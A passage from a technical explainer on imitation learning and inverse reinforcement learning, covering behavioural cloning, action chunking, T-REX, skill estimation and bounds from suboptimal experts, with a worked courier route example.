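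| Style | Expert's time in collision | Learner's time in collision | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.08 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.23 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.11 |
| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.11 |
| Middle lane: ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.01 |

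The nasty driving style shows most clearly that the method doesn't evaluate the expert's driving. The learner hit other cars slightly more often than the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator had been trying to avoid collisions but driving badly, the recordings and the learned policy would have been the same.

The weights usually made sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. The match was looser on other features. For example, the nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%. There was no true reward for evaluating the learner's return, so the evidence for success is that the learner drove similarly to the demonstrator.

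### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning treats the recordings as examples for supervised learning. In its most common form, the learner picks the policy under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable, by minimising

$$-\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi(a|s)$$

over the recorded pairs of states and actions. In a city, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates, it might learn to turn right at a particular intersection. It needs no features, no dynamics and no planner. Robotics relies heavily on it, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that cloning human demonstrations has solved tasks that competing reinforcement learning methods could not.

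The main weakness is that the recordings cover only states the expert reached. After a small mistake, the learner may reach an unfamiliar state and make a larger mistake. Suppose a trip has 100 steps, each worth 1, and the learner errs once in every 1,000 steps along the expert's route. If it never recovers from an error and earns nothing afterwards, it loses about 5 on average. On a trip of 200 steps, it loses about 19, nearly four times as much. If it could recover at once, it would lose only 0.1 on the shorter trip and 0.2 on the longer one.

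According to *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021), worst-case loss generally grows with the square of the task's length for methods that use recordings of the expert alone, but only in proportion to the length for methods that also practise in the environment. Feature matching is in the second group because the learner's feature expectations include the consequences of its own mistakes.

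*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which practice leads the learner to a different action from the expert's. The environment has three rows, the goal is to stay in the top two, and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner sometimes slips down a row on its second step and then stays in that row. A learner trained by cloning still goes straight on the first step, as the expert does, so a slip leaves it in the bottom row. A learner that practises can find out that it should move up first, because a slip then only returns it to the middle.

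In the worst case, though, the number of interactions the learner needs to solve each planning problem grows exponentially with the number of steps. Swamy and colleagues reduce this number by starting the learner's practice runs from states the expert visited, so the learner doesn't have to find those states itself. If every run starts that way, errors can again grow with the square of the number of steps, so their practical algorithm mixes these starts with ordinary ones. This algorithm learned faster than standard IRL on simulated control tasks.

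A learner can also ask the expert for help. In DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, the learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the answers. This can still fail when a state has several good actions. Swamy describes a simulated drone whose expert sometimes passed trees on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger averaged the two and flew the drone into the first tree.

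### How bad are compounding errors?

Later work shows that cloning is better than its reputation in some settings and worse in others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the loss need not grow with the square of the length of the task if the expert's own policy is among the candidates, the expert doesn't randomise and the same policy applies at every step. The proof doesn't assume that the expert is optimal.

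In a simplified version of the argument, a learner chooses among a million policies, one of which is the expert's, and rules out any that disagree with 1,000 recorded trips. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere on 2% of trips has about a two-in-a-billion chance of surviving this test. With 95% confidence, every surviving policy follows the expert from start to finish on at least 98.3% of trips, however long they are. The learner therefore loses at most the whole return on the other 1.7%.

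Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With the total reward held at the same scale, longer tasks were no harder to clone. In their theory, however, the loss can grow with the square of the task's length when the expert randomises.

Continuous actions cause more serious problems. A learner that chooses a steering angle will almost never match the expert exactly, so it is slightly wrong at every step. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that guarantees such as Foster and colleagues' require the learner to match the expert's policy more closely than is feasible with continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert and the dynamics are smooth,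 deterministic and stable.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, prove a similar result by allowing errors to double at each step. Suppose the robot's position is off by a millimetre. In their worst case, that error carries over to the next position, and the robot's reaction to it adds another millimetre. After 20 steps the error exceeds a kilometre. If the robot instead plans ten actions at a time from a single observation, each of the first ten actions responds to the original error and adds only one millimetre. The error reaches 11 millimetres after ten steps and 121 after twenty.

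Planning several actions from one observation is called action chunking, and nearly all large robot training projects now use it. Lazzati and colleagues compared it with choosing one action at a time, and with a delayed policy that chooses one action at a time from an observation several steps old:

| Simulated tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 69% | 89% | 94% |
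| Tool Hang (one precise assembly task) | 28% | 75% | 52% |

The delayed policy doesn't reduce the number of decisions, so its success on Libero-90 suggests that acting on older observations accounts for much of the benefit. Another reason is that people's actions depend on more than the current state. When opening a drawer, for example, the demonstrators paused at the handle for several steps before pulling. A policy that uses only the current state has no record of how long it has waited. On Tool Hang, the delayed policy performs clearly worse than chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to the fact that chunking combines predictions from several delays.

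Cloning also makes the learner reproduce choices that don't affect the return. If two streets are equally good and the courier alternates between them in some intricate pattern, a cloning algorithm has to learn the pattern, while a learner that matches only the return can ignore it. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, use this difference in an algorithm that queries the expert, as DAgger does, but only has to represent the value of each action to the expert. In their simulations it did better than both cloning and DAgger, and it gained the most when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the expert's.

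They also prove that a learner that has only recordings of the expert can't have this advantage in general. Without stronger assumptions, the amount of data it needs grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the policies the expert might follow. Abbeel and Ng's learner avoids this problem because it can use the dynamics to plan.

The best-performing expert isn't always the best one to copy. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to walk and run from camera images by copying experts that had access to the robot's exact state. Some experts had trained with extra motor noise, which made their task somewhat different from the real one. Copying them could give better results than copying an expert trained on the real task, apparently because their actions changed more smoothly from one state to the next and were easier to predict.

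### Where near-optimality helps

Neither feature matching nor cloning requires a near-optimal expert, but assuming one can greatly reduce the number of policies the learner has to consider. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when the dynamics are deterministic, maximum causal entropy IRL gives the same answer as cloning restricted to policies that are optimal for some allowed reward plus the entropy bonus. With random dynamics, the two methods agree given unlimited data.

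Assuming that the expert is near-optimal rules out many policies. If the courier chooses routes by weighing travel time and mud, a learner can predict the courier's turn at every junction in town by estimating just two weights, whereas unrestricted cloning has to learn each junction separately. But if no such weights fit the courier's habits, the assumption rules out the courier's actual policy, and unrestricted cloning will predict the courier better with enough data.

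Near-optimality can also help the learner estimate feature expectations from few recordings. Suppose a barrier diverts the courier on one trip in 20. Ten recordings have a 60% chance of including no diversion, in which case the average features will leave out whatever the courier does after one. Recordings also stop after a fixed number of steps, while the planner's totals may cover an unlimited number of steps.

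Boularias and Chaib-Draa (2010), in *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*, fill the gaps by assuming that the expert is optimal and that the learner knows the dynamics. Their main algorithm modifies maximum-margin planning, which compares the expert's return under candidate weights $w$ with the best alternative. They replace the recorded estimate of the expert's return with

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_E}\; w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

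where $\Pi_E$ contains every policy that takes the expert's action in all the recorded states. The learner copies the expert where it has seen what the expert does, and assumes that the expert would make the best choice under $w$ everywhere else.

They tested this on grids with ten recordings of 50 steps each. The table gives the average reward per step, along with the result of copying the expert's action from the nearest recorded squares:

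| Grid | Features | Expert | Recorded averages | Gaps filled in | Nearest squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Filling in the gaps turned a complete failure into a near match on the first two grids. It didn't help on the third, where every square had its own feature, so the recordings gave no information about the rewards of unvisited squares. Copying from nearby squares worked well on all three grids, because neighbouring squares on an open grid usually have the same best move.

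Simulated car racing was a better test because a car's best action depends heavily on its exact position and speed. Copying from nearby states did poorly. Maximum-margin planning with the recorded averages worked well enough when every race began in the same place. When the starting position varied, it failed, while the version that filled in the gaps came close to the expert.

The method's optimization problem is no longer convex, so the search can get stuck on the wrong weights, although this matters less as the recordings cover more states.

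A learner that fills in the gaps also depends more on the expert than plain feature matching does. Suppose the courier always takes B out of habit, and the learner concludes that mud doesn't matter. Plain feature matching would still reproduce the courier's 6 minutes and 2 units of mud. A learner that fills in the gaps would also assume that, after a diversion, the courier would ride through any amount of mud to save a minute.

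## Doing better than imperfect experts

A learner that matches the expert's features performs about as well as the expert, but one that plans for an inferred reward can do better if the expert's mistakes are random. When a courier takes route A on 88% of trips and B on the rest, a learner that infers roughly the right weights will choose A every time, which saves 0.06 per trip if $t = 0.25$. Planning doesn't help when the courier takes B every day out of habit, because the inferred reward then makes B look like the best route. To do better than this courier, the learner needs information that isn't in the recordings.

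### Knowing which features are good

Sometimes the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters. The courier example already includes this knowledge, since $t$ and $m$ can't be negative. Route A is quicker and cleaner than C, so anyone who dislikes delay and mud should prefer it. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can't use this fact because it allows weights of either sign.

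Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game between the learner and an imaginary opponent. They define the features so that more is always better, which here means minutes and mud saved. The learner picks a policy or a mixture of policies $\psi$. The opponent picks non-negative weights $w$ that sum to 1, and tries to make the learner look as bad as possible compared with the expert. The value of the game is

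$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\, \min_{w}\, \big[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\big]$$

where $\mu$ stands for feature expectations, as before.

Suppose the courier takes route C every day. Compared with C, A saves 2 minutes and 3 units of mud, and B saves 6 minutes and 1 unit. A learner that takes A with probability $p$ and B otherwise saves $6 - 4p$ minutes and $1 + 2p$ units of mud on average. The opponent will put all the weight on whichever saving is smaller, so the learner does best by making them equal. That happens at $p = 5/6$, where both savings are $8/3$. The learner therefore beats the courier by $8/3$ per trip under every permitted weighting.

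By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game, $v^*$, stays the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. The learner can then reply with the optimal policy for those weights, so $v^*$ is the expert's smallest suboptimality gap over all permitted weights. It is therefore never negative, and the guaranteed improvement is positive exactly when no permitted weights make the expert optimal. For the courier who takes C, the smallest gap is $8/3$, at $t = 1/3$. For the courier who takes B out of habit, $v^* = 0$ because B is optimal for any $t$ of at least $1/3$, and the learner takes B too.

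Preparing for the worst weights can also mean saving much less than possible. If mud didn't matter at all, always taking B would save 6 per trip instead of $8/3$. At $t = 0.25$ the loss is small, because always taking A would save only 2.75.

Syed and Schapire find the mixture with an algorithm that adjusts the weights round by round:

1. Start with equal weights on all features.
2. Find the optimal policy for the current weights and calculate its feature expectations.
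3. Shrink the weight on each feature, by more where the learner is further ahead of the expert, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then pick one of the resulting policies at random for each trip.

The learner starts with equal weights and plans to take B. B's lead over C is larger in minutes than in mud, so weight moves towards mud until A becomes the best route. A's lead over C is larger in mud, so weight then moves back towards minutes. The two leads differ by 5 in a round with B and by 1 in a round with A, so the learner ends up with about five rounds of A for every round of B.

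With enough rounds and recordings, the learner's return is at least the expert's plus $v^* - \varepsilon$, with high probability. The number of rounds required grows with $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of features. For Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, it grows with $k \ln k$. Going from 15 features to 1,500 multiplies the new bound by only 2.7.

Syed and Schapire compared the two algorithms in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove as fast as possible and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

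| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Learner matching its features | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Learner playing the game | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Learner matching its features | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Learner playing the game | medium | 0 | 0 |

After watching the fast expert, the learner hits fewer cars than the expert does. It still hits some, because slowing down would make it do worse than the expert if speed is all that matters. The theory doesn't guarantee even this drop in collisions, because the expert is optimal when all the weight is on speed.

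The method also works without an expert. The learner sets $\mu_E$ to zero and looks for the best policy under the worst weights. In the simulator, this produced a policy that drove at medium speed without collisions. On the courier's routes, the learner would always take B, mainly because the numbers for minutes are larger than those for mud, so the opponent puts all the weight on time. If the designer recorded time in hours, the learner would take A on 92% of trips. The units also affect the version with an expert.

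A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. The opponent can then make the two cancel, which forces $v^*$ to zero, and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert.

### Ranking demonstrations

Another option is to ask someone which demonstrations are better. Suppose the courier has only ever taken routes B and D, but says that D is better. Route D, from earlier, takes 8 minutes and crosses 1 unit of mud. It costs $7t + 1$ and B costs $4t + 2$, so $t$ must be below $1/3$. For any such $t$, route A is better than both, so this one comparison is enough to show that the best route is one the courier never took.

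Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. A neural network assigns a reward $\hat r(s)$ to each state. The researchers train it so that better trajectories have higher totals, using the formula

$$P(\tau_j \text{ is better than } \tau_i) = \frac{e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s)} + e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}}$$

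This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two trajectories. Training maximises the probability of the stated ranking, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy for the learned reward. Learning the reward requires neither the demonstrator's actions nor a model of the dynamics. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits the ranking, because it makes all trajectories equally good.

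A dozen ranked demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues trained mostly on short pieces cut from the trajectories. They assumed that a piece of a better trajectory is usually better than a piece of a worse one. For most Atari games, they also chose pairs in which the piece from the better trajectory started no earlier in the game than the other piece, which favors a reward that rises as the player progresses.

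They tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using demonstrations from partly trained programs ranked by their true scores. It beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. Two imitation methods without rankings fell short of the best demonstration in every game. The table shows four of the games, with the average score from the best of three training runs:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
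|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

A high score doesn't always mean that T-REX learned the right reward. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted scores poorly outside the demonstrations. The learner did well because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones. The learned reward predicted scores much more accurately in Breakout, so the improvement there is better evidence that T-REX extrapolated the objective behind the ranking.

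T-REX doesn't need perfect rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated up to about 15% of pairs being ranked incorrectly. When online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations from videos, they agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Brown and colleagues also ranked demonstrations by when they occurred in a program's training, assuming that later attempts are better. This worked nearly as well as the true ranking on most of the robot tasks.

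D-REX, a 2020 extension, creates the ranking automatically. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the learner clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise to the clone's actions and ranks the noisier trajectories lower. This works only if the demonstrator does better than random behaviour. For a courier who always takes C, noise would improve the trips, so the ranking would be backwards. *TROFI* (2025) applies the T-REX formula to learning from a fixed dataset in which only some trajectories are ranked.

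The result also depends on which experts are compared. Kim and colleagues construct an example with three actions, where one expert always takes the best action, two mediocre experts nearly always take the second action, and a bad expert always takes the third. The ranking places the first three experts above the bad one but doesn't compare those three with each other. The second action then appears on the winning side of two comparisons, and the best action mostly on the winning side of one. If the rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, the T-REX formula gives all the reward to the second action. Adding the missing comparisons between the best expert and the mediocre ones would correct this, so the example shows a danger only of incomplete rankings.

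### Estimating each expert's skill

Rankings and known signs come from outside the recordings. When several people made the recordings, the learner can instead try to infer from their behaviour who is good at the task, provided it knows who made each recording.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, call their method IRLEED. They assume that all the experts share a true reward $r$, but that expert $i$ misjudges it by some amount $b_i$ and chooses with its own consistency $\beta_i$:

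$$\pi_i(a|s) \propto e^{\beta_i\, Q_{r + b_i}(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the soft Q-function from the maximum causal entropy model. A low $\beta_i$ describes a careless expert, and a large $b_i$ describes one who consistently wants slightly the wrong thing. The learner estimates the shared reward and every $\beta_i$ and $b_i$ jointly by maximum likelihood. It adjusts each $b_i$ until the model's average features match that expert's, and adjusts the shared reward to match an average over all the experts, weighted toward those with higher $\beta_i$. If the model achieves a higher reward than the expert did, as measured by that expert's own estimated reward, the learner lowers $\beta_i$.

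Without this separation, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning matches the average features of the pooled demonstrations. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the fitted policy performs exactly as well as the experts do on average.

The likelihood alone can't separate the shared reward from the individual errors, because a shared reward of zero with a different $b_i$ for each expert fits just as well. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large errors, which pulls the shared reward towards an average of what the experts seem to want. If one courier acts as though $t = 0.15$ and an equally consistent one as though $t = 0.35$, the average is 0.25 and the errors cancel out. But if every courier misjudges the mud in the same way, the shared reward will contain that mistake. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they can't guarantee recovering the true reward.

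In the first test, on a grid, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from ordinary maximum entropy. But conditions were close to ideal, because the simulated experts followed the model that IRLEED assumes and their errors averaged zero. The other tests are more informative. In a lunar landing task with careless and biased demonstrators, IRLEED achieved 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, while the same underlying method without skill estimates achieved 0.68 times. With a mix of recordings from a trained program and human players, the average score rose from 755 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,182 to 9,336 in Q\*bert. On a simulated hopping robot, IRLEED also did better than the method without skill estimates when trained on a mixture of good and bad recordings, but training on the good recordings alone worked best.

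### Aiming for acceptable behaviour

People may not be trying to act optimally. According to satisficing theory, which Herbert Simon proposed in 1956, people facing a hard decision look for an option that is good enough. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a demonstrator accepts any trajectory whose cost is below some threshold, and that both the threshold and the weights can change from one demonstration to the next. For example, a beginner may be satisfied with a jerky landing that the same person would reject a month later.

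The learner doesn't try to estimate these thresholds. If its trajectory costs no more than the demonstration on every feature, then it is acceptable under any non-negative weights, because the demonstration itself was. Shah and colleagues measure how far a trajectory $\xi$ is from this goal with a quantity called subdominance, which they add up over demonstrations $\tilde\xi$:

$$\text{subdom}(\xi, \tilde\xi) = \sum_k \max\big(0,\; \alpha_k\,[f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)] + 1\big)$$

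Here $f_k$ is the total for cost feature $k$, and $1/\alpha_k$ is the margin by which the learner should beat the demonstration. If both $\alpha$ values are 1, routes A and B each have zero subdominance compared with a demonstration of C. Compared with a demonstration of A, route B has a subdominance of 3, all of it from the mud, and A itself has a subdominance of 2 because it doesn't beat the demonstration. The learner uses subdominance directly as the cost to minimise in reinforcement learning, without first inferring a reward.

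Syed and Schapire's learner is designed to beat the expert's average, whereas this one is designed to beat each demonstration. The difference matters when the expert's standards vary. If the courier took C one day and A the next, the trips averaged 11 minutes and 1.5 units of mud. Route D beats this average on both counts but is muddier than A, so it might have been unacceptable on the second day, perhaps because the parcel had to stay clean.

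The margin also helps the learner meet the standards of demonstrations it hasn't seen. Shah and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the features, a learner that beats a given share of the training demonstrations by the full margin on every feature will satisfy at least that share of new demonstrations on average. For example, a learner that beats 80 of 100 training demonstrations this way is guaranteed to satisfy about 80% of new ones on average.

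In their experiments, T-REX balanced a pole on a cart almost perfectly, but it rarely beat a demonstration on every feature because it moved the cart sideways far more than the demonstrators did. On all five simulated tasks, the main version of their own method beat a demonstration on every feature more often than a randomly chosen demonstration did. It also earned a higher return than the average demonstration on every task, although a version of T-REX with hand-chosen features did much better on the hopping robot.

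Human players' demonstrations on a lunar lander game averaged 173 points. The main version of the method averaged 193, while behavioural cloning averaged −75 and T-REX −569. However, the method's four other variants all scored below the players, between −487 and 6, so success depended heavily on details of the method.

Like the game, this approach requires the sign of each feature. It also requires features that cover what the courier cares about. If the courier cares about noise and nobody recorded it, a route can beat every demonstration on time and mud and still be too noisy to be acceptable.

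### Adding weaker experts to an optimal one

The remaining approach uses upper bounds on how suboptimal each expert is. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the final version of Poiani, Curti and colleagues' work on racing teams, shows how weaker experts can narrow down the reward of an optimal one. A candidate reward must make that expert optimal and keep every weaker expert's suboptimality within its stated bound from every starting state.

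If an optimal courier always takes A, $t$ can be anywhere from 0 to $1/3$, as before. If a second courier always takes B and loses at most 0.5 per trip, $t$ must also be at least $1/4$. This reduces the range to a quarter of its width and rules out the possibility that time hardly matters. A weaker courier who also took A would not have narrowed the range. A weaker expert is most useful if it acts differently from the optimal one and still does nearly as well.

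The same thing happens in an MDP. The feasible rewards for an optimal expert differ in the penalty $\zeta(s,a)$ they assign to each action the expert avoids. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty can be as large as 10. If a weaker expert with a bound of 0.5 always takes one of these actions in some state, its penalty can be at most 0.5. If the expert takes the action only 10% of the time, the constraint may allow a penalty of up to 5. If it never takes the action, the constraint does not limit the penalty.

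The smaller set can take more data to estimate. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the problem is never easier than with the optimal expert alone. It may also take more demonstrations from the weaker experts, especially if they rarely take some actions, because the limit on a penalty depends on how often the weaker expert takes the action.

Poiani and colleagues give some examples of where a bound could come from. A weaker expert might want the same thing as the optimal one but discount the future differently, with $\gamma'$ instead of $\gamma$. Its gap is then at most

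$$\frac{2\,|\gamma - \gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is about 1.8 out of a possible 10 when $\gamma' = 0.89$, and 6.7 when $\gamma' = 0.85$. They derive a similar bound for an expert who is optimal under slightly different dynamics, but it is even looser. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving 3% of an action's probability from one outcome to another pushes the bound above 10, where it excludes nothing. They also derive a bound from how closely the two experts' policies agree. Such a bound is meant to hold for every reward, so it can't rule any out. To narrow the set of rewards, the designer needs to know something about the weaker expert's performance that can't be learned from the policies alone.

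### Learning without an optimal expert

Kim and colleagues do not assume that the experts are optimal. They give each expert $k$ its own bound $\varepsilon_k$ and keep only the rewards that satisfy every bound. This adds one inequality per expert to the linear program for a single near-optimal expert.

Suppose nobody takes route A. One courier always takes B and loses at most 0.5 per trip, while another always takes C and loses at most 2.75. The first bound requires $t \ge 0.25$. For the second, C costs $3 - t$ more than the best route when $t$ is at most $1/3$, and $5t + 1$ more when $t$ is larger, so the bound allows $t$ from 0.25 to 0.35. Under every weighting that satisfies both bounds, A is either the best route or at most 0.1 worse than the best. The learner has therefore found a nearly optimal route that neither courier took, using information that came mostly from the worse courier.

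Adding an expert can't enlarge the set of possible rewards, as long as the earlier bounds stay the same. It shrinks the set exactly when some remaining reward would give the new expert a gap above its bound. Kim and colleagues prove that this happens if the new expert spends enough time on state-action pairs that the earlier experts never visited. For example, if the earlier experts visited 100 pairs and the new one spends half its time on others, a bound below 0.005 on the new expert's gap is sufficient. This number is so small because the rewards in their setup sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, so a typical reward is tiny.

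They measure success by the largest gap that the truly optimal policy has under any remaining reward, which is 0.1 in the courier example. They prove two guarantees about this gap, and both assume that the stated bounds don't exclude the rewards the learner is meant to find.

In the first guarantee, the largest gap is at most

$$\min_{(d,\,\varepsilon)} \big\{\, \|d - d^*\|_1 + \varepsilon \,\big\}$$

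where $d^*$ is the optimal policy's occupancy measure, and $(d, \varepsilon)$ can be any expert's occupancy measure and bound, or any weighted average of these pairs. The proof has two steps. Under any remaining reward, a mixture of experts has a gap of at most the average of their bounds. Switching from the mixture to the optimal policy then changes the return by at most the distance between the two occupancy measures, since no reward is above 1. This guarantee is useful when the experts, or some mixture of them, behave almost optimally.

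The second guarantee doesn't need anyone to be close to optimal. It starts from the fact that an expert's gap has two parts:

$$\text{expert's gap} = \text{optimal policy's gap} + \text{optimal policy's lead over the expert}$$

Under the true reward, the first part is zero, so the expert's gap equals the optimal policy's lead. Under a wrong reward that gives the truly optimal policy a gap above $\delta$, the expert's gap is more than $\delta$ larger than under the true reward, provided the optimal policy's lead is at least as large. If the expert's gap under the true reward was within $\delta$ of its bound, it exceeds the bound under the wrong reward, so the learner can exclude that reward. Kim and colleagues prove that if some expert excludes each such reward this way, the largest gap is at most $\delta$. The comparison can start from any reward under which the truly optimal policy is optimal,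 not only the true one. For a positive $\delta$, finitely many experts are enough if they satisfy a slightly stronger version of the condition.

In the courier example, at $t = 0.45$, route A is 0.7 worse than the best route, and C is 2.55 worse than A. The second courier's gap would therefore be 3.25, above the bound of 2.75. This excludes the reward even though A's lead over C is slightly below its true value of 2.75, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

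### Tests with narrow experts

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that can shorten the way to a goal. In one set of experiments, the first expert knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on, until the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each expert knew only one portal, and each a different one. Experts ignored the portals they didn't know. The learner saw 100 trajectories from each expert, and the researchers set every bound to 0.1. They compared the results with maximum entropy fitted to all the experts together. The table gives the optimal policy's gap under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps:

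| Experts | Method | One expert | Twenty experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Combined bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Combined bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy barely improves with narrow experts because it favours what most of them do. Each added expert knows what to do at only one of the 20 portals, so it adds far more mistakes than corrections to the recordings. Kim and colleagues prove that favouring the majority can fail even when one expert is almost optimal, because enough bad experts will outweigh it. In their own method, a bad expert does no harm if its bound is suitably high, because almost any reward satisfies that bound.

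These numbers come from experiments that fixed $\beta$ at 1 for every expert, so maximum entropy might have done better with tuning. More importantly, a constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure and satisfy all the bounds, so neither guarantee rules it out.

Kim and colleagues therefore have the learner choose, from the remaining rewards, the one that most separates the experts' average return from that of a baseline policy the designer believes is much worse. They also suggest requiring a minimum penalty on actions that no expert takes, or adding comparisons between experts. If the designer knows that one expert outperforms another by some amount, a reward that is equal everywhere no longer fits, just as it doesn't fit a ranking in T-REX.

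Their second test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The task was to answer arithmetic questions by calling tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each of five simulated experts could use one tool and wrote a placeholder whenever it needed another. The researchers trained the model to score answers, then checked how often it preferred a correct answer to one with a single wrong tool. This rate rose from 0.637 with one expert to 0.752 with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 0.323, which is worse than guessing.

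The improvement from 0.637 to 0.752 is evidence that combining narrow experts helps. But most of the advantage over maximum entropy was already present with one expert, so combining bounds can't explain that part. A more likely reason is the baseline, which consisted of answers with placeholders in every position. This gave the learner direct evidence that placeholders were bad, and maximum entropy didn't use that evidence. The test also only scored answers and didn't train a model to produce better ones.

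### How accurate the bounds must be

A bound that is too high is safe but less useful. If the designer knew only that the courier on route C loses at most 3 per trip, instead of 2.75, then $t$ could be as high as 0.4, and the possible loss from taking A would rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The guarantee that works without a near-optimal expert has the same weakness, because it needs experts whose gaps are within $\delta$ of their bounds. In practice, the designer has to know quite precisely how far from optimal those experts are.

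A bound that is too low can exclude the true reward. This happens if the designer wrongly assumes that the courier who takes B is optimal. Together with the bound for the courier who takes C, this assumption leaves only values of $t$ from $1/3$ to 0.35, and B is at least as good as A for all of them. If the true value is 0.25, a learner that takes B loses 0.5 on every trip, the same as the courier it was supposed to surpass. The learner gets no warning that one of the bounds is false, because some values of $t$ still satisfy both.

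In the portal experiment, a single value of 0.1 worked well for experts of very different skill, which gives some reason for optimism. But the researchers could check the results against the true optimal policy, which a designer with real experts usually can't do. The designer may also find it easier to judge which of two people drives better than how far each falls short of the best possible driving.

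## Acting where the expert cannot be copied

A learner sometimes can't do what the expert did. A delivery robot may be too wide for a footpath the courier uses, the same steering may send a bicycle in a different direction on ice, or the courier's usual route may be closed. In MDP terms, the learner has different actions or dynamics from the expert. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a rule fitted to their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do next. Knowing what they want would help, since a courier who dislikes mud will still dislike it after a flood. But the learner has only a set of rewards that fit the old behaviour, and different actions may be optimal under each of them in the new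 environment.

### A closed route

Suppose a flood closes route A and the town opens a diversion, route D, which takes 9 minutes and crosses 1 unit of mud. (The route D in earlier examples was a minute quicker.) The learner has only seen the courier take A. The remaining routes cost:

- Route B: $4t + 2$
- Route C: $9t + 3$
- Route D: $8t + 1$

C is never the best choice, and B is better than D when $t$ exceeds $1/4$. If the courier was exactly optimal, $t$ is between 0 and $1/3$, so the learner can't tell whether to take B or D. By choosing A over B, the courier showed only that avoiding a unit of mud is worth at least two minutes. D takes three minutes longer than B and avoids one unit of mud, so the learner needs to know whether avoiding a unit is worth three minutes.

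The learner can still limit its regret. Taking D when B is better loses $4t - 1$, which is at most $1/3$ for an optimal courier. If the courier was only within 0.5 of optimal, $t$ can be as high as $5/12$ and the loss as high as $2/3$. Taking B when D is better loses $1 - 4t$, which reaches 1 if the courier doesn't mind time at all. Choosing between B and D at random, with the right probabilities, gives a slightly better guarantee on average:

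| Choice | Worst regret, optimal courier | Worst regret, courier within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 1 | 1 |
| Always D | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Best random mix of B and D | 1/4 | 2/5 |

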